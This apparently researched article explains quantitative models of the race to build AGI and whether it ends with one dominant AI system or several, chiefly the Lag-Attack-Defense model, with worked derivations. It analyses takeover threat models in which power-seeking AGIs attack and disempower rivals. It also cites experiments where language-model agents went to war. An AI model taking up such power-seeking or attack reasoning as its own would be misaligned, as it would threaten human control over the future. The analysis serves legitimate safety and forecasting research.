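# Modelling the odds of one winner or several in the race to build advanced AI

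## What the models predict and the choices that come first

Many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The race between them may leave one AI system or actor dominant, or several that keep one another in check. Researchers call the first outcome unipolar and the second multipolar, and a few have built models that estimate the probability of each.

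In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through a case in which one AI developer is six months ahead of another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who have built a model of the race, return to it in a draft paper. If each developer needs a year to get from human-level AI to a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, the first nine months bring the system to what Bostrom calls the crossover point. After that, it does most of the work of improving itself and needs only three more months. The first developer then has a superintelligence at month 12, while the second, which started at month 6, reaches the crossover point at month 15.

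Bostrom concludes that the first developer would gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a technological or other lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not dispute the timetable, but they do not draw the same conclusion from it. In their Lag-Attack-Defense (LAD) model, the outcome depends on whether the leading system can complete an attack before the system behind it completes a defence, even if progress speeds up late in development.

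### The terms

In a unipolar outcome, one AI system or actor ends up permanently able to prevail over all others. In a multipolar outcome, two or more survive with enough power to check one another. A decisive strategic advantage is a position rather than an outcome, since whoever holds it might choose not to use it.

A third term, "singleton", is often treated as a synonym for a unipolar outcome. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. This definition does not require a winner. *Superintelligence* counts a democracy, a tyranny, one dominant AI, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves as possible singletons. Two rival AI systems that both survived and signed an agreement neither could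 break would also form one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model rules this out by assuming that AI systems cannot avoid conflict through bargaining.

The leader is the competitor that reaches the relevant capability first, and a laggard is one that reaches it later. The lag is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's.

The two accounts of the six-month case define "takeoff" differently. For Bostrom, it runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. For Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, it starts when an AGI is created and ends once the system is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. That endpoint could come well before superintelligence, or after it if the developers keep the system confined for long enough. Bostrom's one-year takeoff therefore covers a different interval from takeoff in the LAD model.

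### What kind of model this is

The models are causal. They link the outcome to the factors that produce it, so a user can change one factor, hold the rest fixed and work out the effects. For example, if a regulator delayed the first developer by four months, the six-month lead would shrink to two, and a causal model gives the new odds. An average of experts' guesses doesn't show how the delay would change the odds, however good the experts are.

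The models are also parametric, meaning that their answers depend on a few numbers. The LAD model has four, all durations, and any other factor can affect the result only by changing them. For instance, attacks and defences both take longer if the first AGIs have no Internet access, and both take less time if the systems are already very advanced at the end of takeoff. Using only durations keeps the model small enough to use, but it tends to leave out factors that don't obviously translate into time, such as how much stronger one side is at the moment of the attack.

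Nobody knows the durations, so the modeller describes each with a probability distribution, which records how likely they think each range of values is. In an invented example, a modeller might give a 20 per cent chance to a lag under three months, 50 per cent to one between three and nine months, and 30 per cent to anything longer. The model uses these distributions to calculate the probability of the outcome. A result of 70 per cent would reflect the modeller's uncertainty about the inputs, but not about whether the model has the right structure.

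### Choosing the competitors, the outcome, the period and the condition

A modeller must decide who is competing before calculating anything. In the LAD model, the competitors are AI systems with goals of their own, and developers matter only through their effect on timing. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and notes that the blocs could equally be single countries. A modeller could also treat companies as the competitors. This choice can change the answer even if the facts stay the same. For example, two AI systems built by rival companies in one country would be separate competitors in the LAD model but part of a single bloc in Sytsma's. If that bloc pulled far ahead and both systems survived, the result would be unipolar among blocs but multipolar among systems.

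The next decision is what counts as dominance. In the LAD model dominance is total, because an attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. Sytsma measures something much milder, a decisive economic advantage (DEA), in which economic feedback makes an early AI lead widen instead of fade. He states that a DEA is not a claim about coercive dominance and need not last for ever. Nor does it have to be large, because the definition concerns the direction of the gap and the forces behind it. He separately marks the simulated runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The runs in which the lead keeps widening but stays below that mark also count as DEAs, though the leader's income at year 20 is on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's, which few people would call domination.

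Both models treat the outcome as either one winner or several, although it is a matter of degree. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay, describes a spectrum. At one end, a single global authority controls one superintelligent system and keeps order through surveillance. At the other, AI agents, people and mixed organisations cooperate under shared rules. A handful of national AI projects would fall somewhere between. To estimate a probability, a modeller has to choose where on the spectrum to draw the line between one winner and several, and the estimate depends on that choice.

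The models also cover different periods. The LAD model has no end date and allows one round of attack and defence, whose result it treats as final. Sytsma ends his runs after 20 years. Where AI progress feeds on itself, the runs that reach the hundredfold gap take about ten years on average, so a ten-year window would have missed many of them.

Knowing the end date can also change how competitors behave. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on games in which language-model agents could attack one another. When the agents knew that a game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. The game is stylised, but the result is a reason to be wary of any model that gives its players a known end date.

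The last choice is what to condition the probability on. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out to find the probability of a unipolar outcome given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists. By "strategic" they mean, roughly, that the system plans using a model of the world good enough to predict what gaining and keeping power would do for it. They also assume that such a system can improve itself and will do so if able. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that people might avoid the threat by never building such systems or by detecting and disabling them in time.

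A conditional probability is easy to misread as a forecast. Suppose a modeller puts the chance that a power-seeking AGI ever exists at 40 per cent, and the chance of a unipolar outcome, given that one does, at 70 per cent. The chance of getting a unipolar outcome by this route is then 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 per cent. Quoting the 70 on its own more than doubles it. (Both inputs are made up.)

Sytsma assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human labour, that people can deploy it reliably, and that nobody loses control of it. The LAD model starts from systems that pursue power for themselves, which is close to the loss of control that he excludes. Very few futures may fit both models.

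The headline figures measure different things, so it would be a mistake to average them or to infer from them that Sytsma, the economist, is less worried than Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a probability of at least 0.92 for a unipolar outcome from one set of illustrative guesses, with lags of months and attacks and defences that take days. That figure is a degree of belief that one AI system could disable another. Sytsma's figure is the share of simulated runs in which one economy outgrows another by enough to reach the hundredfold income gap. It is 52.8 per cent in one set-up, with a six-month head start and capital that adjusts quickly. Most inputs are drawn evenly from deliberately wide ranges, and Sytsma does not offer the result as a forecast.

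### Which outcome is safer

People care about the answer mainly because they think it affects whether humans keep any say over the future. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer. Their argument starts by supposing that any given AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match those of humanity. If one system defeats all the others, the survivor has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so humanity will have some powerful advocates. If the systems' alignment is independent, the chance of at least one aligned survivor is 65 per cent with ten systems and 88 per cent with twenty.

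The assumption of independence matters a lot here. If every developer trains its systems in much the same way, a flaw in the method could misalign all of them together, and in the extreme case a hundred systems would offer no better odds than one. Greater variety makes the systems' outcomes more independent, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that a more varied population of AGIs might be harder to align with a single strategy. Variety may therefore also lower each system's chance of being aligned.

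It is also unclear how much a friendly minority could do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an aligned group may be enough once it reaches a critical mass, and that humans might have influence inside a coalition even when most systems are not aligned, as small states do in international politics. This is hard to reconcile with their model, in which AI systems cannot bargain their way out of conflict. Both could hold if bargaining starts later, once each surviving system has a working defence and attacking no longer pays. But then human safety would depend on some system extending its defence to cover people, which the LAD model does not represent.

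Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take seriously the opposing worry that several powerful AI systems might fight a long and pointless war, in which humanity could become a civilian casualty even if many of the systems were aligned. They accept that if such wars are likely enough, a single gamble on one winner could be safer.

There is a little experimental evidence on how such fights might start. In the multipolar treatment of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, 51 of the 65 wars involved more than one attacker. Letting agents communicate made war less likely, but a larger share of the wars that broke out had a single attacker. These counts describe how many attackers were involved in a game's wars, and they can't be used to estimate how often real systems would fight or how long a war would last.

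*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds other dangers of a world with many powerful actors: more of them could obtain AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons, any of them might attempt a takeover, and self-interest could lock them all into results that nobody wants. The unipolar dangers it lists include a single point of failure and values fixed permanently by whoever wins. Another arises during the race itself. Rivals who merely believe that someone is about to take over might strike first with existing weapons, so even an attempt at dominance that would have failed could be catastrophic. The essay, which also promotes the Foresight Institute's grants for decentralised technology, describes the two sets of risks as hard to weigh and suggests that the multipolar ones may be the lesser evil.

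In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition, even without war, can push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, as he thinks it did with the rise of agriculture. He names three conditions that could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defence. The first would be a singleton, but the third is compatible with a multipolar world, which suggests that the number of powers left is not all that matters. Several powers are much better able to resist competitive pressure if each can easily defend itself.

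Competition can also do harm before anyone has won. If making a system safe takes time, a developer with a rival close behind risks losing its lead by doing so, and a multipolar outcome usually requires close rivals. However, Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, points out that in a world with a single winner, alignment must be perfect at the first attempt. He also thinks a multipolar outcome is more likely, partly because the gaps between competitors are narrow.

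The models are useful even before any of this is settled. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend measures that make a multipolar outcome more likely, and they tell readers who think a single winner is safer to reverse each one. A harder problem is that their question assumes a power-seeking system exists. More AGI projects would mean shorter lags, and so a better chance of several survivors once there is such a system. But they would also make it harder for humanity to hold back from building one, or to catch and disable it in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that adding projects may not make people safer overall, even though it raises the probability of the outcome they prefer.

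## Writing the race as a comparison of times

The LAD model starts from the premise that a powerful AGI can pursue its goals more freely if no other system is strong enough to stop it. The first AGI therefore has a reason to attack any potential rival as soon as it can, and any later AGI has a reason to expect the attack and prepare a defence.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe the race with four durations:

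- Takeoff time (TT) is the length of an AGI's takeoff, in the LAD model's sense of the word.
- Lag time (LT) is the length of the lag between the leader and the laggard.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs, again after takeoff, to plan a defence and put it in place.

### Deriving the condition

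Imagine a clock that starts when the leader's takeoff does. The leader finishes takeoff at time TT, so the earliest it can attack is TT + AT. The laggard starts its takeoff at LT, finishes at LT + TT and has a defence at LT + TT + DT. The attack comes first, making the outcome unipolar, if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT.

In the invented example below, takeoff lasts 60 days, an attack takes 20 and a defence takes 10. Only the lag differs between the columns.

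| Event | Day, with a 30-day lag | Day, with a 5-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leader starts takeoff | 0 | 0 |
| Laggard starts takeoff | 30 | 5 |
| Leader finishes takeoff | 60 | 60 |
| Laggard finishes takeoff | 90 | 65 |
| Leader's attack | 80 | 80 |
| Laggard's defence, if it survives that long | 100 | 75 |
| Outcome | Unipolar | Multipolar |

With the longer lag, the attack comes ten days before the laggard finishes takeoff. With the shorter lag, the defence is in place five days before the attack. The outcome changes at a lag of ten days, which is AT minus DT, the head start the leader requires.

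If attacks and defences take equally long to prepare, the required head start is zero and the leader wins however small its lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this as a bias towards offence. To survive, the laggard must prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by enough to make up for the lag.

AT and DT need care when several kinds of attack are possible, because the leader needs only one that works. The online essay *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that if defence turned out to have the advantage in nanotechnology, a hostile superintelligence would attack by other means, so the question is whether at least one technology favours offence over every available defence. A modeller who estimates the two times from cyberattacks alone may therefore make the laggard look safer than it is.

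### What the model assumes

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions:

1. The first AGI to finish takeoff either attacks or pursues other goals, and the other either defends or pursues other goals (fixed roles).
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can, unless a successful attack stops it (automatic behaviour).
3. Both know which of them started takeoff first (positional awareness).
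4. There are only two AGIs.
5. An attack succeeds if its target has no completed defence, and otherwise fails (deterministic outcomes).
6. There is only one round of attack and defence.
7. Each AGI chooses what to do without knowing what the other has chosen (private deliberation).
8. The AGIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Positional awareness and private deliberation have no effect yet, because both systems act automatically. They will matter only when a later version of the model lets the systems choose. The fifth and sixth assumptions matter much more. Together, they mean that a completed defence holds against any attacker, however strong, and that the leader never gets a second try.

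This is easier to accept for computer security, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say heavily influenced their thinking, than for other kinds of conflict. They advise against using the model for a conflict between an AGI and humanity, which would probably look more like a conventional war. Humans also have no takeoff, so it's unclear what the lag would be.

The eighth assumption may surprise people who study war, many of whom think rational opponents should prefer a bargain because both lose something by fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by citing two exceptions that the political scientist James Fearon identified in 1995. Bargaining can fail if each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. They think both exceptions apply here. A laggard has no reason to make concessions to a leader that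 would still gain from attacking it afterwards. But they allow that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep an agreement, which would favour a multipolar outcome.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then relax the first four assumptions but only sketch how to relax the others. Their paper is a 2023 draft, and there is no sign that they published a revised version. The Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* and *Simon Goldstein* pages both list it without a journal, although they mark another paper by the two philosophers as published in *AI & Society*. These pages cover work from a fellowship at the centre, so they may not record later publication.

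### When takeoff time stops cancelling

The cancellation also assumes that takeoff lasts equally long for both AGIs, which is not among the eight assumptions. This may not be true. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention the "alignment tax", the idea that aligning a system constrains it and so makes it slightly less capable than an unaligned one. Safety work could also take time, for example if a developer keeps its system confined for longer while testing it.

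If TT₁ is the leader's takeoff time and TT₂ the laggard's, the condition becomes

AT < LT + DT + (TT₂ − TT₁).

The term in brackets lengthens the lag if the laggard is slower, shortens it if the leader is slower, and is zero if both take the same time, however long that is.

In the example with a 30-day lag, suppose the leader's developer adds safety testing and its rival adds none. The leader still wins if the testing takes up to 20 extra days, and both systems survive if it takes between 20 and 40. Beyond 40 days, the system that started second, which had less safety testing, finishes takeoff more than ten days before the other. It then wins, because the model gives the role of attacker to whichever system finishes first. One developer's caution can therefore change which system wins, as well as whether either does.

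Delay is dangerous for a laggard too. In the example with the 5-day lag, the laggard's defence is ready only five days before the attack, so the outcome changes from multipolar to unipolar if the laggard delays by more than five days. If both developers did the same amount of extra testing, neither example's outcome would change.

Equal takeoff times are irrelevant only if attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) stay fixed. Longer confinement may make both developers' systems more advanced on release, and so faster at attacking and defending. If it cut AT from 20 days to 8 and DT from 10 days to 4, the required head start would fall from 10 days to 4. A leader five days ahead of its rival would then win, although it would have failed before.

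Attack and defence times could also differ between systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that the model needs only minor changes to allow for this, but they prefer the simpler version because the modeller has to guess the probabilities for every extra duration.

### The factors behind the durations

In the model, the outcome depends directly on only three durations, LT, AT and DT. Every other factor affects the outcome only by changing one or more of these durations. Two races with the same three durations must therefore end the same way, however else they differ.

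The number of projects affects the odds mainly by changing LT. With more projects, there are more systems at intermediate levels of capability, so the gap between the first and second projects is likely to be smaller. Sudden jumps in capability have the opposite effect, because a long time might pass between the first project's jump and the second's.

Secrecy and copying also affect the outcome by changing LT. If the leader publishes its methods, or a rival steals them, the laggard can start its takeoff sooner. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes the common view that trade and stolen technology will keep rivals close together. In the diagram, that view concerns only the arrow from copying to a short lag. Even a short lag is enough for a single winner if the required head start is shorter still.

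An AGI could also keep its capabilities secret from its rivals. This could make an attacker less confident, but the model doesn't include confidence because it assumes that attackers always attack.

Work on a system's defences affects the outcome through DT. If human engineers find and patch weaknesses before takeoff ends, the laggard has less of this work left to do itself.

Resources have arrows to both AT and DT. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader wins narrowly, because the attack is ready at 100 and the defence at 101. They then suppose that limiting the resources available to AGIs makes attacks and defences each take 50 per cent longer. An attack now takes 150 and a defence 75. With the lag still at 51, the defence is ready at 126, well before the attack.

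This works because the required head start has grown from 50 to 75 while the lag has stayed the same. If defence already took longer than attack, no such limit would help, since the leader would need no head start. The lag might also change. Elsewhere in the paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that limiting resources would have the advantage of slowing AGI research in general. If this also stretched the lag by 50 per cent, to 76.5, the defence would be ready at 151.5 and the leader would win again. The measure helps only if it slows attacks by more than it slows the laggard's arrival.

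### Bostrom's six-month lead

The shape of takeoff, meaning whether progress is steady or speeds up, has no arrow in the diagram. Bostrom thinks it does affect the outcome, because if takeoff starts slowly and then speeds up, the distance between competing projects will tend to grow.

In Bostrom's six-month case, the leader passes the crossover point at month 9 and reaches strong superintelligence at month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this part of his book, cautions that the shape of his growth curve is probably meant as an example rather than a prediction.

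The follower reaches superintelligence at month 18, still exactly six months behind the leader. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, another online essay, compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate one after the other as they join a motorway. The distance between the cars grows, but the second always passes each point the same number of seconds after the first. The essay applies this to projects that keep all their ideas to themselves. The leader has more ideas to work with and so adds new ones faster, but the follower always needs the same amount of time to reach the leader's current position. Bostrom's argument is about the distance, while the LAD model uses only the time.

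For example, if takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, after which an attack takes eight months and a defence takes one, the leader attacks at month 20. The follower finishes takeoff at month 18 and has a defence at month 19, so the LAD model gives a multipolar outcome. Moving the crossover from month 9 to month 3, while keeping takeoff at a year, would not change this result. But it would weaken Bostrom's argument considerably, because at month 12 the follower would already be three months past its own crossover.

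A supporter of Bostrom could reply that eight months is far too long. The leader spends six months as the world's only superintelligence, which should be plenty of time to disable a much weaker rival. If the attack took two months, it would come at month 14 and the LAD model would also give a unipolar outcome. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the value of AT, which the model can accommodate.

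The remaining question is whether a completed defence would hold against an attacker far more capable than the defender. In the LAD model, it always does. If relative capability decides conflicts, however, a defence that would stop an equal might be useless against a leader that is far ahead, and the shape of takeoff matters after all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept this and leave open which way of modelling conflicts between AGIs is better.

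In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage led by Katja Grace (2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. The United States had a lead in time on either view, but the participants disagreed about whether the attack would have been strong enough. A LAD modeller could represent a shortfall in strength as a longer AT, the time needed to build enough bombs, but would first have to decide how many were enough, which is a question about relative strength.

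Grace raised a different difficulty with Bostrom's example. Before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. If so, a follower that starts six months later might have better tools and need less time. If it reached the crossover in six months instead of nine, it would have a superintelligence at month 15, halving the lead to three months. In the LAD model's terms, this is a case of unequal takeoff times.

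Bostrom's wider argument may depend more on the lag between projects than on the shape of takeoff. According to a critical post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he expects takeoff to last anything from minutes to years, and the delays between projects to resemble the years or decades that separated nations in earlier technological races. With a lag of several years and an attack that takes weeks, the LAD model also gives one winner, whether or not progress speeds up.

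### From all-or-nothing to graded outcomes

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, which turn what each side brings to a contest into a result. For instance, a model of a ground invasion might use the number of troops on each side to calculate how many get across the border. The LAD model contains a very simple contest success function, which equals 1 (a successful attack) if AT < LT + DT and 0 otherwise.

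This produces an abrupt change at the boundary. In the resources example, the leader wins by a single unit of time, and with a lag of 49 instead of 51 it would certainly lose its chance. A modeller who finds this implausible can keep the same durations but let the probability of success rise gradually with the leader's margin:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(LT + DT − AT))).

The parameter k sets how quickly the odds change with the margin. If the times are in days and k is 0.1, a margin of one day gives the leader a 52 per cent chance. With resources limited, the attack comes 24 days after the defence is ready, and the leader's chance falls to 8 per cent. Limiting resources still helps the laggard, but it doesn't turn certain defeat into certain survival as it did under the original rule. As k increases, the formula gets closer to that rule.

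This version still ignores relative capability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention two formulas that include it, using C₁ and C₂ for the computing power that the leader and the laggard spend on the conflict. In the ratio version, the leader's chance of success is

C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ),

where m sets how much an advantage counts. A leader with twice the laggard's computing power has a 67 per cent chance if m is 1 and 89 per cent if m is 3. The second version depends on the difference instead:

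1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁))).

The difference and ratio versions can give very different results. A lead of 101 units to 100 counts for as much as a lead of 2 to 1 in the difference version, but for almost nothing in the ratio version.

To combine either formula with the LAD model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest describing how a quantity such as capability grows from the start of each AGI's takeoff. The probability that an attack succeeds then depends on how much of that quantity each side has when the attack happens. If the attack fails, both systems survive, so the remaining probability goes to the multipolar outcome, not to a victory for the laggard.

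Under the ratio version, the shape of takeoff affects both the odds and when the leader should attack. Bostrom's example shows this if capability is put on an invented scale, with human level at 1, the crossover at 4 and strong superintelligence at 100, and grows at a steady percentage rate within each stage. With m set to 1, an attack by the leader at any point between months 6 and 9 has a 72 per cent chance of success. By month 12 the chance is 98 per cent, although the lead is still six months. If capability instead grew at one steady percentage rate from 1 to 100 over the year, the chance would be 91 per cent throughout months 6 to 12.

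The choice of formula can affect whether waiting helps the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that if capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning will stay constant or rise over time, which is one of their reasons for doubting that a laggard could secure peace. This is true in the difference version, but the ratio version requires at least exponential growth, as the table shows for a fixed lag.

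| How capability grows | Leader's chance, difference version | Leader's chance, ratio version |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | Constant | Falls towards 50 per cent |
| Exponentially | Rises | Constant |
| Faster than exponentially | Rises | Rises |

Under linear growth and the ratio version, a laggard that can delay an attack improves its odds, so concessions might be worth making after all. The graded models are more realistic than the simple rule in allowing a strong attacker to overcome a weak defence. However, they need a growth curve and a value for m or k, and there are no past conflicts between AGIs to estimate them from.

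## Turning uncertain times into a probability

The rule AT < LT + DT depends on three durations that nobody knows. The least demanding way to get a probability from it is to judge only how the durations rank from shortest to longest.

### Ranking the durations

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat exact ties as impossible, which leaves six possible orders. The table shows the outcome of each order and its probability. The probabilities are the guesses behind their figure of 0.92. They are for lags that last months, attacks that take days and defences that take about half as long.

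| Order, longest first | Outcome | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | Unipolar | 0.70 |
| LT > DT > AT | Unipolar | 0.20 |
| DT > AT > LT | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| DT > LT > AT | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| AT > LT > DT | Depends on the lengths | 0.04 |
| AT > DT > LT | Depends on the lengths | 0.04 |

If a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins even with no lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the attack comes before the laggard finishes takeoff. At least one of these conditions holds in each of the top four rows, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is at least 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.92.

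This is only a lower bound because the leader can also win in the other two orders, where the attack takes longest. With an attack of 10 days, a lag of 8 and a defence of 5, the laggard's defence is ready 13 days after the leader's takeoff, three days too late. If the lag is 3 days instead, the defence is ready on day 8 and both systems survive. The ranking alone doesn't determine the outcome when the attack takes longest, so the true probability could be anywhere from 0.92 to 1. A modeller who thinks the leader would win half of these doubtful cases would estimate 0.96.

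Almost all of the 0.92 comes from the three orders in which the lag is longer than the attack time, which add up to 0.91. Comparing attack with defence adds only 0.01. Even if the modeller learned for certain that defences are quicker than attacks, the bound would fall only to 0.90 (0.70 divided by the remaining 0.78). Evidence that lags last days instead of months would lower it far more.

The method works well here because the attack is unlikely to take longer than both the lag and the defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the bound would be much lower for someone who thinks that attacks are slow, defences quick and lags fairly short. Even then, the leader can still be likely to win. If an attack takes about 30 days, the lag is about 20 and a defence takes about 15, the attack is almost certainly the longest of the three, so the bound is close to zero. But the leader will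 usually win, because the lag and the defence together take about 35 days. To work that out, a modeller has to use the durations themselves, not just the chance that the attack is the longest.

### Using means and spreads

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's other method gives each duration a normal distribution, or bell curve. The modeller supplies a mean and a standard deviation (SD), which measures spread. About two-thirds of the probability lies within one SD of the mean.

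The leader's margin is LT + DT − AT, and the outcome is unipolar if the margin is above zero. Sums and differences of independent normal variables are also normal, so the margin has a bell curve of its own, with

mean = mean LT + mean DT − mean AT

SD = √(SD(LT)² + SD(DT)² + SD(AT)²).

The calculation adds all the squared spreads, including the one for AT, because uncertainty about a number makes the result less certain whether the number is added or subtracted. The probability of a unipolar outcome is then Φ(mean / SD), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

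The table works through Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's two examples, with each duration given as mean ± SD. They don't state a unit, but the numbers make sense as days.

| LT | AT | DT | Mean margin | SD of margin | Mean / SD | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 57 | √11 ≈ 3.3 | 17.2 | About 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 | √19 ≈ 4.4 | −2.75 | About 0.003 |

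Both answers are close to certainty partly because the spreads are narrow. The earlier durations of 20 days for the lag, 30 for the attack and 15 for the defence, with SDs of 3, 3 and 1, give a less extreme result. The mean margin is 5 days and its SD is again 4.4, so the probability is 0.87. The ranking method's lower bound for the same beliefs is only about 0.01.

One flaw is that a bell curve has no lower limit, so it gives some probability to negative attack and defence times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that modellers can safely ignore this unless they need extremely precise predictions. That is reasonable for their examples, where the worst case is a defence time of 3 ± 1, which has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being negative. It is less reasonable when the modeller is very uncertain. A defence time of 3 ± 3, for example, has a 16 per cent chance of being negative.

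A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, avoids the problem because it allows only positive values. But the distribution of a sum of lognormal durations has no simple formula, so the usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the three durations at random many thousands of times and counts how often AT is less than LT + DT.

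The formula for the SD also assumes that learning one duration would reveal nothing about the others. This is doubtful for AT and DT, since more capable systems would probably be faster at both attacking and defending. If ρ is the correlation between them, from −1 to 1, the SD becomes

√(SD(LT)² + SD(DT)² + SD(AT)² − 2ρ × SD(AT) × SD(DT)).

A positive correlation shrinks the spread because a surprisingly quick attack tends to come with a surprisingly quick defence, and the two partly cancel. The mean stays the same, so the probability moves further from one half. With ρ at 0.8, the 0.87 rises to 0.91 and the published 0.003 falls to 0.0007.

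The correlation could also be negative. If AI systems contain many hidden weaknesses, attackers will find one quickly and defenders will need a long time to fix them all. The spread of the difference between the two times then grows, and at ρ = −0.8 the probability falls from 0.87 to 0.85. These shifts are small because the defence time has an SD of only one day. They would be larger if both times were very uncertain.

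### Deriving the lag from a race

Both methods require the modeller to guess the lag directly. Another approach derives it from the number of developers and how long each is likely to take.

Suppose n developers work independently, and each one's development time has an exponential distribution with a mean of m months. (This m is unrelated to the exponent in the ratio formula for conflict.) The chance that a given developer is still working after t months is e^(−t/m).

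This distribution is "memoryless", meaning that past work tells us nothing about how much remains. If a developer has not succeeded by month s, the chance that it will still not have succeeded w months later is

e^(−(s+w)/m) / e^(−s/m) = e^(−w/m),

which doesn't depend on s. At the moment the first developer succeeds, each of the other n − 1 therefore faces the same wait as if it had just started. Each has a chance of e^(−w/m) of taking more than w further months. Since they are independent, the chance that all of them do is the product of n − 1 such terms:

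P(lead longer than w) = e^(−(n−1)w/m).

With a mean of 48 months, the chance that the first developer leads the next by more than six months is 0.88 with two developers, 0.61 with five and 0.32 with ten. The average lead, m / (n − 1), is 48 months, 12 months and just over five months in these three cases.

In the LAD model, w is then the required head start, AT minus DT. Six months is a long head start to require. If the leader needs only ten days, it has a 94 per cent chance of a sufficient lead even with ten developers. The number of developers matters only if the required head start is substantial compared with the average lead. If an attack takes no longer than a defence, the number of developers doesn't matter.

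A modeller who is unsure of the required head start should calculate the probability for each possible value and average the results, rather than put the average head start into the formula. For example, suppose the head start is equally likely to be zero or 12 months. With ten developers, the formula gives a probability of 1 for zero months and 0.11 for 12, so the right answer is 0.55. Using the average head start of six months would give 0.32.

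Developers can also differ in speed. With two of them, whose means are m₁ and m₂, let λ₁ = 1/m₁ and λ₂ = 1/m₂ be their rates of success. The first developer finishes ahead of the other with probability λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂), and its rival then takes more than w further months with probability e^(−λ₂w). Adding the same calculation for the other developer gives

P(lead longer than w) = [λ₁e^(−λ₂w) + λ₂e^(−λ₁w)] / (λ₁ + λ₂).

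If one developer has a mean of 24 months and the other 72, the chance of a lead of more than six months is again 88 per cent. The faster developer has a 69 per cent chance of getting such a lead and the slower one 19 per cent. In this case, unequal speeds hardly change the chance of a long lead, but they greatly change who is likely to have it.

### Where the formula comes from

The assumptions behind this formula come from the economics of patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes most or all of the reward. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms whose completion dates are random and exponentially distributed. Each firm's spending determines its rate of success, and its chance of winning is its rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. This is again the ratio formula for conflict, with an exponent of 1 and rates of discovery in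 place of computing power.

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) lets firms change their effort as the race goes on. The firms build up knowledge, and each addition is equally likely to be the one that brings success. Reinganum calls this an extremely "diffuse" belief, because it amounts to having no idea how much knowledge the discovery needs. She also distinguishes succeeding, which any firm may do, from winning, which means succeeding first.

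Economists have used patent-race models mainly to study who wins and how hard the firms try. The gap between the winner and the next firm matters much less if the winner's patent shuts that firm out anyway. The formula for the lead applies the same assumptions to that gap, which is central to the LAD model.

Two of Reinganum's results suggest that m should not be treated as constant. In her model, firms work faster as time passes, so a developer's chance of succeeding in the next month rises, and leads would tend to be shorter if the first success comes late. She also finds that adding rivals makes each firm try harder if patents are perfect, but may make it try less hard if imitators are rewarded. If going from two developers to five cut each one's mean from 48 months to 36, the chance of a six-month lead among the five would be 0.51, compared with 0.61 if the mean stayed at 48.

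### How much the exponential assumption matters

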